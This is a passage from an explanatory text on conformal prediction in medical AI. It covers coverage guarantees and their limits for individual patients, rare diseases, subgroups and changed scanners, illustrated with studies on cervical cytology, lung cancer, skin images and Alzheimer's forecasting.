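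Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, argue that coverage and size are not enough to judge a prediction set, because a set can contain the right answer along with answers that no expert would consider. Three neural networks sorted small image tiles from 301 Pap smears from a hospital in rural Kenya into normal cells, low-grade lesions, high-grade lesions and artefacts. The calibration set had 1,441 tiles. For 438 test tiles from 25 other slides, four experts each chose one label, and the majority label counted as the truth.

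They compared three scores. The first was 1 − p, as above. The second, adaptive prediction sets, lists the classes from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the true class. If a network gives 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and the second class is true, the score is 0.80. A new tile's set then takes classes from the top of its list until their total passes the threshold, so it always has at least one. The third adds a penalty for long lists. At an error rate of 10%, the ranges across the three networks were:

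| Score | Coverage | Average classes in a set | Share of listed classes that an expert chose | Share of experts' classes that the set listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 81–86% | 1.25–1.46 | 83–86% | 60–64% |
| Adaptive | 91–94% | 1.71–1.93 | 75–80% | 71–74% |
| Adaptive with penalty | 92–94% | 1.71–2.02 | 73–80% | 71–74% |

Both adaptive scores reached their target, but a fifth to a quarter of the classes in their sets were ones none of the four experts had chosen. The sets also omitted more than a quarter of the classes that at least one expert had chosen. Across all the error rates tested, the set matched the experts' set exactly for about a third of the tiles. Hagos and colleagues warn that clinicians may assume every label in a set is meaningful because the set usually contains the right one.

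That is a harder test than conformal prediction is designed to pass, since its guarantee covers only the single true label. Four opinions are also a small sample. If 15% of all cytology experts would call a tile low-grade, there is about an even chance that none of the four did, and the set would be right to include that label. The experts also often disagreed (their agreement score was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Even so, a pathologist who sees two or three labels will take them all as real possibilities, and at present some of them are not.

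The result for the 1 − p score is more worrying, because its coverage was 81% to 86%, below the 90% target. Hagos and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. The most likely reason is that the calibration and test tiles were not exchangeable. High-grade lesions made up 3.6% of the calibration tiles and 8.9% of the test tiles. Tiles from one slide also resemble each other, so 438 tiles from 25 slides provide less independent evidence than 438 unrelated tiles would.

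The sets also did not reliably grow when images were unfamiliar. When the researchers tested the three networks on bone marrow cells, which none had been trained on, the sets grew for only one network. On artificially noisy smears, they grew for only one of the other two.

### Intervals for a measured quantity

The same algorithm works for blood pressure or any other numerical outcome, but with a different score. The simplest score is the size of the model's error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction for a patient with characteristics x and y is the true value. Suppose the 90th smallest error among 99 calibration patients is 20 mmHg. A patient with a predicted systolic pressure of 120 mmHg then gets a prediction interval of 100 to 140, and a patient with a prediction of 160 gets 140 to 180.

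Every patient's interval has the same width because the method adds and subtracts the same threshold for each prediction. This is a problem if some patients are harder to predict than others. If half the patients are young people with stable readings and half are older people whose readings vary widely, the interval might contain the truth for 99% of the young and 81% of the old, which still averages 90%. The method can adjust for this by dividing each error by an estimate of how variable that patient's readings are, then multiplying the resulting threshold by the same kind of estimate for the new patient. The interval is then wider for patients whose readings vary more, but it still extends equally far above and below the prediction.

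Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès set out in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), removes that restriction too. For 90% coverage, the developer trains a model to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of blood pressure for patients with given characteristics. The training penalises errors unevenly to achieve this. For the 95th percentile, an estimate that is too low by some amount costs 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The two percentiles form a first interval, which may not contain the truth as often as it should, so the calibration set corrects it. The score is

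s = max(lower − y, y − upper)

which is the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and is negative if the value falls inside. If a patient's range is 118 to 138 and the reading is 145, the score is 7. If the reading is 130, it is −8. When the 90th smallest score is 4, the method moves both ends out by 4, so that a range of 118 to 138 becomes 114 to 142 and a range of 125 to 175 becomes 121 to 179. A negative threshold would narrow them. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* uses this method for a device that estimates blood pressure without an inflatable cuff.

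The correction is the same number of mmHg for everyone. Differences in interval width all come from the percentile model, so if that model misestimates how much older people's readings vary, calibration won't correct the error.

### When follow-up is incomplete

Some screening models predict a time, such as the number of years until a cancer appears. Many patients in the records have not had the event by the time the study ends or they stop attending, so researchers know only that their time to the event is longer than their follow-up. Statisticians call these patients censored. The algorithm can't score them because their true event time is missing, and leaving them out would bias the result towards people whose events came early.

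Most conformal methods for survival times give a lower prediction bound. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) describes it as a time beyond which a patient should survive with probability at least 1 − α. A four-year bound with an error rate α of 10% is a claim that, on average, at least 90% of patients remain event-free past their own bounds.

*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) first reviews methods for studies in which researchers know how long they could have followed each patient, for example because the study closed on a fixed date. The first method drops patients who joined too late to have, say, five years of possible follow-up. The remaining patients may differ from new ones. For example, if older people tended to join late, the remaining patients are younger on average than new patients, so the method gives more weight to the older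 ones.

When patients can drop out at any time, researchers estimate each patient's chance of still being under observation at the time of the event and weight that patient by its inverse. A patient with a 25% chance of remaining that long counts as four people, to make up for three similar patients who left. Some newer methods also give an upper limit, but only for patients whose event the study would probably have observed.

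The rank argument needed only exchangeable cases, but with the weights, coverage also depends on a model of who drops out. If the sickest patients leave for reasons missing from their records, the bound will be too optimistic. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026), which tests such bounds on models that read pathology slides, relies on a guarantee that is only approximate and becomes more accurate as the number of patients grows. According to the paper, PathGen, another pathology system, reports conformal bounds without accounting for censoring.

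### Venn-Abers prediction: two probabilities for one patient

A clinician needs a probability to compare a patient with a decision threshold, and a prediction set does not provide one. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced a method that gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, each an estimate of the chance that the patient has the disease.

Venn-Abers prediction builds on isotonic regression, which recalibrates a model's scores. It sorts calibration patients by score and merges neighbours into groups until the share with the disease never falls as the score rises. Each patient's estimated risk is the share with the disease in her group. Venn-Abers prediction fits this regression twice for every new patient, adding her to the calibration set first as a healthy person and then as a person with the disease. Her estimated risk is p₀ in the first fit and p₁ in the second.

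Suppose her group contains 39 calibration patients with similar scores, four of whom had the disease, and adding her does not change the grouping. Then p₀ is 4/40, or 10%, and p₁ is 5/40, or 12.5%. If the group had only four calibration patients, one of whom had the disease, p₀ would be 1/5, or 20%, and p₁ would be 2/5, or 40%. A wide gap between p₀ and p₁ therefore means that few calibration patients had similar scores.

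Vovk and Petej prove that the probability matching her true diagnosis is perfectly calibrated. This again follows from exchangeability, because once she is in the calibration set with her correct label, she is equally likely to be any member of her group, so her chance of having the disease is the share of her group that has it. But nobody knows which of the two probabilities is the calibrated one until she is diagnosed, and *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) emphasises that the theorem gives no guarantee about the other.

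The theorem does not prove that the pair contains the patient's own risk, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) states that the pair "is guaranteed to contain the true probability". Vovk and Petej describe a predictor that ignores every fact about the patient and still satisfies the theorem's guarantee. Applied to the 10,000 screened women of whom 80 have cancer, it would give every new woman the pair 80/10,001 and 81/10,001, or 0.80% and 0.81%. Both numbers are well calibrated and the gap is tiny, but a woman with an obvious tumour would get the same pair as everyone else.

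The original version has to retrain the model twice for each new patient. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) presents a faster version that trains the model once and repeats only the isotonic regression. It also argues that probabilities are more useful than conformal sets for decisions, because a doctor can weigh probabilities against the benefits and harms of acting. If a programme calls women back at a risk of 10%, a pair of 20% and 40% supports recall because both are above the threshold, but a pair of 8% and 14% falls on either side of it and leaves the decision open.

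Software that needs a single number can combine the two as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which turns 20% and 40% into 33%. Vovk and Petej advise against discarding the pair, since the gap between the two values indicates uncertainty. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the gap to measure how uncertain a model is about whether a patient's medication needs to change. The gap reflects only how precisely the calibration set estimates the risk at a given score, so it can be narrow for a patient whose score is misleading.

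## What a coverage guarantee says about one patient

Suppose a clinic gives a patient a prediction set with 90% coverage. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the 90% is an average over patients and calibration sets. It is not necessarily the chance that this set contains her diagnosis.

### The luck of the calibration set

A clinic normally collects one calibration set, calculates one threshold and uses it for every new patient. The threshold's true coverage is then fixed at the share of the patient population whose scores are no larger than the threshold. If the calibration patients happened to be easy to diagnose, the threshold is too low and coverage stays below 90% until the clinic recalibrates.

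With ten calibration patients and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. The true coverage is below 85% only if all ten patients came from the 85% of the population with the lowest scores. The chance of that is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out the general case. With n calibration patients and an error rate α, let l be (n + 1)α rounded down. If no two scores are equal, the true coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, which describes how a proportion varies between 0 and 1. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while its lower tail gives the chance of a bad calibration set. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving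 the spread takes about four times as many patients. For a target of 90%, the distribution gives these figures:

| Calibration patients | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | Below 0.001% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, checked this on images of colon tissue. They trained a model on 10,000 images to recognise nine tissue types, then calibrated it many times on small separate sets. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images per set, the shortfall disappeared. These results agree with the formula, as expected, because the formula doesn't depend on the model or the disease.

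Papers often say that the coverage guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. This is true on average over many calibrations, but a clinic that calibrates once can get coverage above or below that average. Kladny and colleagues worry that clinicians who hear the claim will settle for calibration sets that are too small.

Vovk's result also offers a remedy, which is to aim for more than 90% coverage. A clinic that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can set the error rate at about 8.5% if it has 1,000 calibration patients. With 50 patients, it must lower the rate to 3.9%, which makes the prediction sets larger. With 28 or fewer, it can be that sure only by listing every diagnosis for every patient. Kladny and colleagues consider such guarantees useful only for very large calibration sets, which may be unattainable in medicine. That seems too pessimistic for a screening programme,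 which can often obtain 1,000 labelled cases, although few of those patients will have the disease.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each patient

A large calibration set removes most of the chance variation in coverage, but the 90% is still an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions of how far a drug will lower blood pressure are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

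Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which means that among people with exactly their features, the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population. The argument, for a woman whose mammogram looks healthy, goes like this:

1. Suppose a method did guarantee 90% coverage for every exact combination of features, whatever the population.
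2. Imagine a second population that is identical to the real one, except that all the women whose mammograms are nearly indistinguishable from hers have cancer. Let there be one such woman in a million.
3. A dataset of 1,000 patients would include none of these women 99.9% of the time. The two populations therefore produce the same data almost every time, and the method gives her the same set.
4. In the second population, her set must include "cancer" at least 90% of the time. It must therefore do so in the real population as well. (Making the group of similar women ever smaller removes the "almost" from step 3.)

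The same argument works for "no cancer" and any other diagnosis, so the method would have to list each possible diagnosis for her at least 90% of the time, regardless of what her mammogram shows. For a measured quantity such as blood pressure, at least 90% of the intervals would have to be infinitely long. Vovk notes that one absurd method meets the requirement by ignoring the patient and listing every diagnosis 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

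The proof depends on features so detailed that no two patients share them exactly. If a model used only sex and ten-year age band, the clinic could calibrate separately on the many patients in each combination. The proof also depends on making no assumptions about the population. Most doctors would dismiss the second population in step 2 because they believe that similar mammograms mean similar risks. Under an assumption of that kind, some methods approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. A clinic's sets can therefore work about equally well for everyone, although no guarantee of this holds for every population.

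Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% coverage. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would amount to 0.5% of the population, which is at most 5% of that subgroup. The resulting intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can make them substantially narrower.

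The difficulty is that "every" group includes arbitrary collections of people whom no doctor would think of as a group. Guarantees become possible for a limited list of subgroups, such as age bands or patients within some distance of each other on their measurements. For groups defined by distance, however, Barber and colleagues proved that the crude method is again the best available once the number of measurements per patient is more than twice the number of patients. A mammogram has millions of pixels, so distance has to be calculated on a much shorter summary of the image.

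### Why the risk itself is harder still

A similar argument limits what anyone can say about a patient's risk. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considered intervals that contain the patient's true risk at least 90% of the time on average across patients, whatever the population. This is a weaker requirement than 90% coverage for each patient. She proved that if no two patients share exactly the same features, any such interval must also contain the patient's outcome, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

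The reason is that Imrey and Dawid's two populations produce the same records. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. In the first population, everyone has a risk of 50%. In the second, half have a risk of 100% and half a risk of 0%, and the two groups are mixed so finely across feature values that no dataset can show the pattern. An interval that contains a sick patient's true risk in the second population has to contain 100%. Because the data look the same, the method must produce the same intervals in the first population, even though everyone's true risk there is 50%.

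Barber also calculated how wide these intervals have to be. If every patient has the same risk p, no higher than 50%, the average width at an error rate α (below 50%) is at least

p/(2α) if p is no larger than α, and 1 − α/(2p) if p is larger.

With α at 10%, the minimum width is 90 percentage points at a risk of 50%, 25 points at a risk of 5%, and 4 points at a risk of 0.8%, the prevalence in the earlier breast screening example. That last width is five times the risk. The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data cannot bring the width below this minimum. Barber gives a method that comes close to the minimum when the data allow a good estimate of the risk, so the bound is not just an artefact of the proof.

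For patients at intermediate risk, a prediction set will usually include both outcomes, as Barber notes, and an assumption-free interval for their risk will be too wide to use. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for measured quantities. Without assumptions, finding the median blood pressure of people exactly like a given patient is as hard as predicting her next reading.

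Intervals from logistic regressions such as CRASH can be much narrower because the developers assumed a particular equation for the risk, and that equation may be wrong. Barber suggests relaxing the target instead, for instance by covering a smoothed version of the risk. For a clinician, this smoothed risk would resemble the average risk among similar patients, which a calibrated model already estimates.

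### Is the uncertainty personal?

Some medical writing on conformal prediction ignores these limits. In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023) argue that accuracy across a population doesn't help a patient who asks her doctor "Are you sure?", and that conformal prediction turns a rough population-level idea of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In their example, a patient with a headache gets a list of possible diagnoses instead of the single most likely one. They write that the list is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis with a confidence that the clinician chooses, such as 95%.

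Hullman and colleagues cite this article as an example of misreading the 95% as applying to the prediction set in front of the doctor, and compare the mistake to the common misreading of confidence intervals. The 95% describes what would happen over unlimited new patients and repeated draws of the calibration set.

Hullman and colleagues are right about what the coverage number means, as the two-label case shows. A set with both labels is always correct and an empty set is always wrong, so anyone who has seen the set already has more information than the average coverage provides.

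Banerji and colleagues also describe the method as comparing a patient with "a group of similar observations". The standard algorithm compares her with the entire calibration set, whether or not those patients resemble her. Their citations for tools that they say can produce personalised measures of uncertainty include the paper in which Vovk proved that coverage for each patient is impossible without assumptions.

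The method builds the list of possible diagnoses from the patient's own data, so a typical migraine can lead to a short list and an ambiguous headache to a long one. The list is therefore specific to the patient, although the 95% coverage guarantee is not. Its length helps a doctor decide whether to order another test, unlike a single diagnosis with no measure of doubt. How closely the length matches the difficulty of the case depends on the model and the score, and the coverage guarantee does not ensure a close match.

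Banerji and several of the same co-authors have since moved closer to their critics. In *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), they still call for rigorous personalised assessments but say the statistical frameworks for them are "currently incomplete".

### Methods that come closer

In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) start by restating conditional coverage. Each patient gets a mark of +0.1 if her prediction set contains her diagnosis and −0.9 if it doesn't. Marginal coverage is exactly 90% when the marks average zero. Coverage is 90% for each kind of patient when the marks average zero under every weighting of the patients, including one that counts only patients exactly like a given patient.

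No method can guarantee coverage for every weighting of patients, so the user chooses a list of weightings. A weighting that counts only women over 70 gives a guarantee for women over 70. Another could count only women with dense breasts, and the two groups may overlap. The usual alternative, setting a separate threshold for each group, does not allow overlaps.

The method replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the patient's features. It fits this threshold by quantile regression, with the same uneven penalties as in the blood pressure example. For each possible diagnosis, it adds the new patient to the calibration data with the score she would have if that diagnosis were true, and refits the threshold. The diagnosis goes into her set if its score is no larger than her refitted threshold.

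With a 90% target, each group's coverage is at least 90% and at most 90% plus

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population).

With five groups and 1,000 calibration patients, coverage is between 90% and 95% for a group that makes up 10% of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out sets far larger than necessary. These figures are again averages over calibration sets, and a group with only ten calibration patients can have lower coverage by chance, just as a clinic with ten can. For richer families of weightings, where exact coverage is impossible, Gibbs and colleagues estimate the coverage that the method actually achieves.

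The user still has to decide which differences between patients matter. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, choose two variables that apply to any image classifier. They noticed that ordinary conformal sets miss the true diagnosis most often when the model is confident and wrong, so one variable is the model's confidence. The other is a trust score, which is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest one inside it. A low score means that the image lies closer to another diagnosis than to the predicted one. Their threshold varies with both variables.

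On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the average gap between the 90% target and the coverage in each bin of cases with similar confidence and trust fell from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points. But the average set grew from 4 labels to 22. On another collection, with many rare classes, the gap fell from 5.6 to 1.7 points and the sets became smaller.

In their medical test, Kaur and colleagues used photographs of 114 skin conditions. With the new method, the average coverage gap across six skin types fell from 1.9 to 1.7 points, and coverage for the worst-served type rose from 86% to 87%. Both changes are about as large as the margins of error. The average set contained 27 conditions with the ordinary method and 30 with the new one, which is too many for a dermatologist to use as a shortlist. They acknowledge that the method may not help when the trust score is a poor guide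 to whether the model is wrong.

### Measuring the gap that remains

A clinic cannot calculate coverage for one patient, but it can check whether misses are concentrated in certain groups. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends splitting a test set by a feature such as age and reporting the coverage of the worst group. It also suggests splitting by the size of the prediction set, which requires no decision about which features matter. If sets with one diagnosis contain the correct one 80% of the time and larger sets 97%, the single-diagnosis sets omit the correct diagnosis too often.

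Such checks need many patients in each group. If the true coverage is 90% everywhere and each group has 30 test patients, chance alone will make a group's measured coverage differ from 90% by about 4 points on average. A reader could mistake this for a real difference. Another check is to search the feature space for the slice with the lowest coverage, but with little data this also finds problems that aren't there.

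Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, test whether coverage varies between kinds of patient. They take test patients with known diagnoses, record whether each patient's prediction set contained the true diagnosis, and train a second model to predict this from the patient's features. If coverage were 90% for every kind of patient, no model could do better than answering "90%" for everyone. If the second model does better than that on patients it was not trained on, coverage must vary.

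With a suitable scoring rule, the size of the improvement also estimates the average distance between a patient's coverage and 90%. In one artificial example with ordinary conformal sets, the estimate was 7.6 percentage points. An imperfect second model tends to underestimate this distance, so a result near zero may only mean that the model missed the pattern or that the features don't contain it. This check, like any other, would miss the one-in-a-million group in Vovk's argument.

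### How to word it for a patient

Suppose the clinic has calibrated on 1,000 of its own patients at an error rate of 10%, and the headache patient's list contains migraine and one other diagnosis. The clinic would be wrong to tell her that there is a 90% chance her diagnosis is one of these two.

A clinician could correctly tell a patient, "We tested this method on 1,000 of our earlier patients. For about 90 in every 100 patients like them, its list of possible diagnoses includes the right one. For people with exactly your symptoms and test results, the number could be higher or lower, and we can't tell you which."

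## Coverage for rare diseases, subgroups and changed populations

Prediction sets with 90% coverage can omit the true label for one patient in ten. Because this guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all patients, it does not determine how many of the patients with omitted labels are sick.

### How low coverage among the sick can fall

Overall coverage is an average of the coverage among the sick and the coverage among the healthy, weighted by the prevalence π. Coverage among the healthy cannot exceed 100%, so

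π × (coverage among the sick) + (1 − π) ≥ 1 − α

and solving for the coverage among the sick gives a floor of

max(0, 1 − α/π).

At an overall error rate of 10%, coverage among sick patients is guaranteed to be at least 80% if half the patients are sick, but there is no guaranteed minimum if 10% or fewer are sick. At the 0.8% prevalence of the breast screening example, a tool that cleared all 10,000 women would miss every cancer and still have 99.2% coverage, above the 90% target.

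The conformal algorithm can meet a 90% coverage target while covering few or none of the women with cancer. In a calibration set of 999 women, about eight of whom have cancer, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. The 99 highest scores can lie above it, and all eight women with cancer could be in that group. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same problem in models that predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Overall coverage met its 90% target, but coverage of the rarer class fell to 38.9% in one comparison and to 4.2% on a heavily imbalanced dataset. On a dataset with nearly equal classes, the shortfall was only 0.6 percentage points.

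A clinic could try to fix this by lowering the overall error rate, α. To guarantee 90% coverage among women with cancer, it would have to set α at 0.08%. The threshold would then be at or near the highest score in the calibration set, and most women's prediction sets would probably contain both "cancer" and "no cancer".

### A separate threshold for each class

A better remedy is to calculate one threshold from the calibration patients with cancer and another from those without. For a new woman, the clinic compares each label's score with that label's threshold. The rank argument then applies within each class, so the prediction set for a woman with cancer includes "cancer" at least 90% of the time. The clinic can also choose a different error rate for each class, such as 5% for women with cancer and 10% for healthy women.

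The difficulty is finding enough cancers. With five calibration cancers and an error rate of 10%, the threshold should be the sixth smallest of five scores, which does not exist. The method then treats the threshold as infinite and puts "cancer" in every set. Nobody is released, which is safe but saves no work. As Li and colleagues show, this happens whenever a class has at most ⌈1/α⌉ − 2 calibration cases (the brackets mean rounding up). For breast screening at 0.8% prevalence, the minimum numbers are:

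| Error rate among cancers | Calibration cancers needed | Screened women needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 1,100 |
| 5% | 19 | about 2,400 |
| 1% | 99 | about 12,400 |

A programme that enrols 2,400 women will have fewer than 19 cancers almost half the time. To be 90% sure of having at least 19, it needs about 3,100 women.

Even 19 cancers give a poor threshold, because the threshold equals the score of the cancer that the model rated least suspicious. If that cancer was almost invisible and the model gave the woman a risk of 0.1%, the tool can release only women with a risk below 0.1%. The threshold is also unstable, so with a 95% target there is a 14% chance that the true coverage among cancers is below 90%.

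Some tools choose among many diagnoses, a few of which have no calibration cases. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes how to predict a threshold for such a class from its description, using the classes that do have data. This method keeps the marginal coverage guarantee but does not guarantee coverage for the class itself.

### A lung cancer audit

Li and colleagues compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class in 123 people with non-small-cell lung cancer, 28 of whom (22.8%) died within 24 months. The outcome was death within that time rather than the presence of disease, so a "release" here means that the tool cleared a patient as likely to survive. They used two models, one based on clinical data and the other on radiomics (numerical features taken from scans), both trained on another group of patients in which deaths were more common.

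A model trained where deaths are common can overstate the risk where they are rarer. The researchers therefore corrected each model by adding one constant to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average estimated risk matched the observed death rate. They split the 123 patients at random 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to set the correction, another 31 to set the conformal thresholds at an error rate of 10%, and the remaining 61 for testing.

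| Rule | Clinical model: review rate | Clinical model: deaths released | Radiomics model: review rate | Radiomics model: deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| One threshold, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Class thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

For the clinical model, the correction cut the review rate by more than half and lowered marginal coverage only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the tool now released 39% of the patients who died, and in the worst 5% of splits it released at least 77% of them.

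Before the correction, the prediction set included "death" for every patient who died, so all the misses were survivors, whom a clinician would have reviewed anyway. After it, 39% of the 22.8% of patients who died were missed, or 8.9% of all patients, and the total miss rate was 9.0%. The correction left the number of errors unchanged but shifted nearly all of them to patients who died, for whom errors mattered most.

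Adding a constant to every patient's log-odds does not affect the class thresholds, because it keeps the scores within each class in the same order. It can affect a single threshold set on scores from both classes, because it moves the two classes' scores in opposite directions.

Class thresholds released very few patients who died, mainly because they released hardly anyone. The 31 calibration patients included about seven deaths on average, and roughly three-quarters of splits had fewer than the nine needed. Li and colleagues also tried larger calibration sets. With 61 patients, the chance of having too few deaths fell to 1%, but the review rate was still 85%, and the tool released 6.6% of the patients who died. A calibration set of that size contains about 14 deaths, and the threshold is usually still set by the patient with the lowest predicted risk among those who died. More deaths would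 help, but a model that ranks patients poorly will need a high review rate however many deaths the calibration set contains.

The audit is small and retrospective. It excluded 88 of the original 211 patients because of missing data or short follow-up, and all 200 splits reuse the remaining 123, so the splits are not independent evidence. These patients already had a cancer diagnosis, and their death rate was almost 30 times the prevalence of cancer in breast screening. The exact percentages would not carry over to a screening programme, but the same mechanism would apply, and its effect is worse when the disease is rarer.

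### Subgroups of patients

The same lower limit applies to any group of patients. Under a 90% guarantee, coverage can be as low as 50% in a group that makes up a fifth of all patients.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) measured coverage on skin images showing seven conditions. They trained five neural networks and calibrated each one ten times on 500 images. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for moles, the most common condition, and below it for the other six, including melanoma. A dermatologist would want higher coverage for those six than for moles. Mehrtens and colleagues note that separate thresholds could correct this, but that each combination of diagnosis, skin colour and sex would need its own calibration images. They add that a hospital with that many images might do better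 to use them to improve the model.

In another skin-image study, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) present conformal prediction as a way to measure fairness. They used a Google model to turn photographs into numerical summaries and trained a small classifier on these. One dataset had 23,254 images, mostly from white patients, and the other had 12,209 from a hospital in Korea. With a target of 80%, overall coverage was almost exactly 80% in both. In the first dataset, the true diagnosis was one of the two most probable labels in the set between 80% and 100% of the time for men and women in three age bands.

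A set contains the true diagnosis whenever that diagnosis is one of its top two labels, so coverage in each group must have been at least as high as these values. That is hard to reconcile with an overall coverage of almost exactly 80%, unless every group was close to 80%. Coverage by group would have settled the question, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not report it. Their comparison of ethnic groups also compares two datasets with different cameras and diagnoses.

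*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports fairly stable coverage by age, sex and other characteristics on images of skin and oral lesions, although the prediction sets varied in size between groups. The paper attributes this stability to the method being distribution-free. However, the distribution-free guarantee applies only to average coverage, not to each subgroup, so the stability is a property of the models and datasets tested.

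In the most detailed audit, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast brain and memory measurements in Alzheimer's disease 12, 24 and 48 months after a first visit, using two models and two groups of 400 and 658 people. Each forecast came with a band meant to contain all of a patient's measurements at once. Before looking at the results, they chose one subgroup to check for each of nine attributes, such as age, sex, genetic risk and severity of dementia. This was usually the subgroup at highest risk.

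With a single threshold, coverage was more than a percentage point below target in 44% of the high-risk subgroups. Separate thresholds for each subgroup did worse, falling short in 71%. (The paper's abstract says that the single threshold failed in 57 of 68 combinations, but that figure seems to include cases where either method failed.) Subgroups defined by genetic risk or severity fell short by 6.1 points on average. Demographic subgroups had no average shortfall, but coverage was about 5 points below target for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points below for people with little education.

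Zhong and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is that some subgroups are harder to predict than the population as a whole, so a threshold shared by all patients gives them intervals that are too narrow, however much data there is. Among people with more severe dementia, intervals with a 90% coverage target contained the true value 82.5% of the time. That figure comes from only 40 visits, so the pattern across many subgroups is more convincing than any single result.

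The second cause is that some subgroups have too few calibration cases to set their own threshold. For a measured quantity, this makes the band infinitely wide. The researchers considered that useless and used the largest observed error instead, so a subgroup with three calibration cases has an expected coverage of 75%. Among people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, coverage was 58% against a target of 95%.

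Their fix gives each subgroup its own threshold but calculates it from more people. They train ten models, each on nine tenths of the patients, and pool the errors each model makes on the remaining tenth. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per subgroup from about 17 to 78. They also never let a subgroup's threshold fall below the one for everybody. Coverage then reached the target in 91% of the high-risk subgroups. For people with more severe dementia, it rose from 82.5% to 90%, but the bands became about twice as wide. Pooling also weakens the theoretical guarantee to about 80% coverage when the target is 90%. Coverage was still only 91% at a target of 95% for people with both the gene variant and severe dementia, a subgroup with about 12 calibration visits.

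An improvement in a subgroup's coverage across many hospitals may also shrink or disappear within individual hospitals. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths among 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 American hospitals. They used separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, because doctors order tests for some patients and not others. With test patients from all hospitals pooled, this reduced the worst group's average gap from the 90% target for all three of their models, from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for logistic regression. Measured within each hospital, the improvement was smaller for all three models, and the gap grew for one of them. Pooling hides errors that cancel out, since a hospital with 85% coverage and one with 95% average to 90%.

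### New scanners, new sites and changed prevalence

Every guarantee so far assumes that new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients. A new scanner can break this assumption even if the patients stay the same. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial tool on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The median score on the tool's 100-point scale was 10 for Siemens images, 8 for GE and 3 for Philips. With the same cut-off for all three, the tool found 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips machine.

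Separate cut-offs raised the figure for Philips to 77.1% and reduced the share of all mammograms that the tool flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. The Philips images included only 35 cancers, so the margins of error are wide. Blum and colleagues also chose the cut-offs on the same mammograms that they used to test them, which tends to make results look better than they would on new mammograms. They suggest that programmes may have to stop using the tool on some machines. A conformal threshold is also a cut-off on a score, so one calibrated on Siemens images would drop "cancer" from too many Philips patients' sets.

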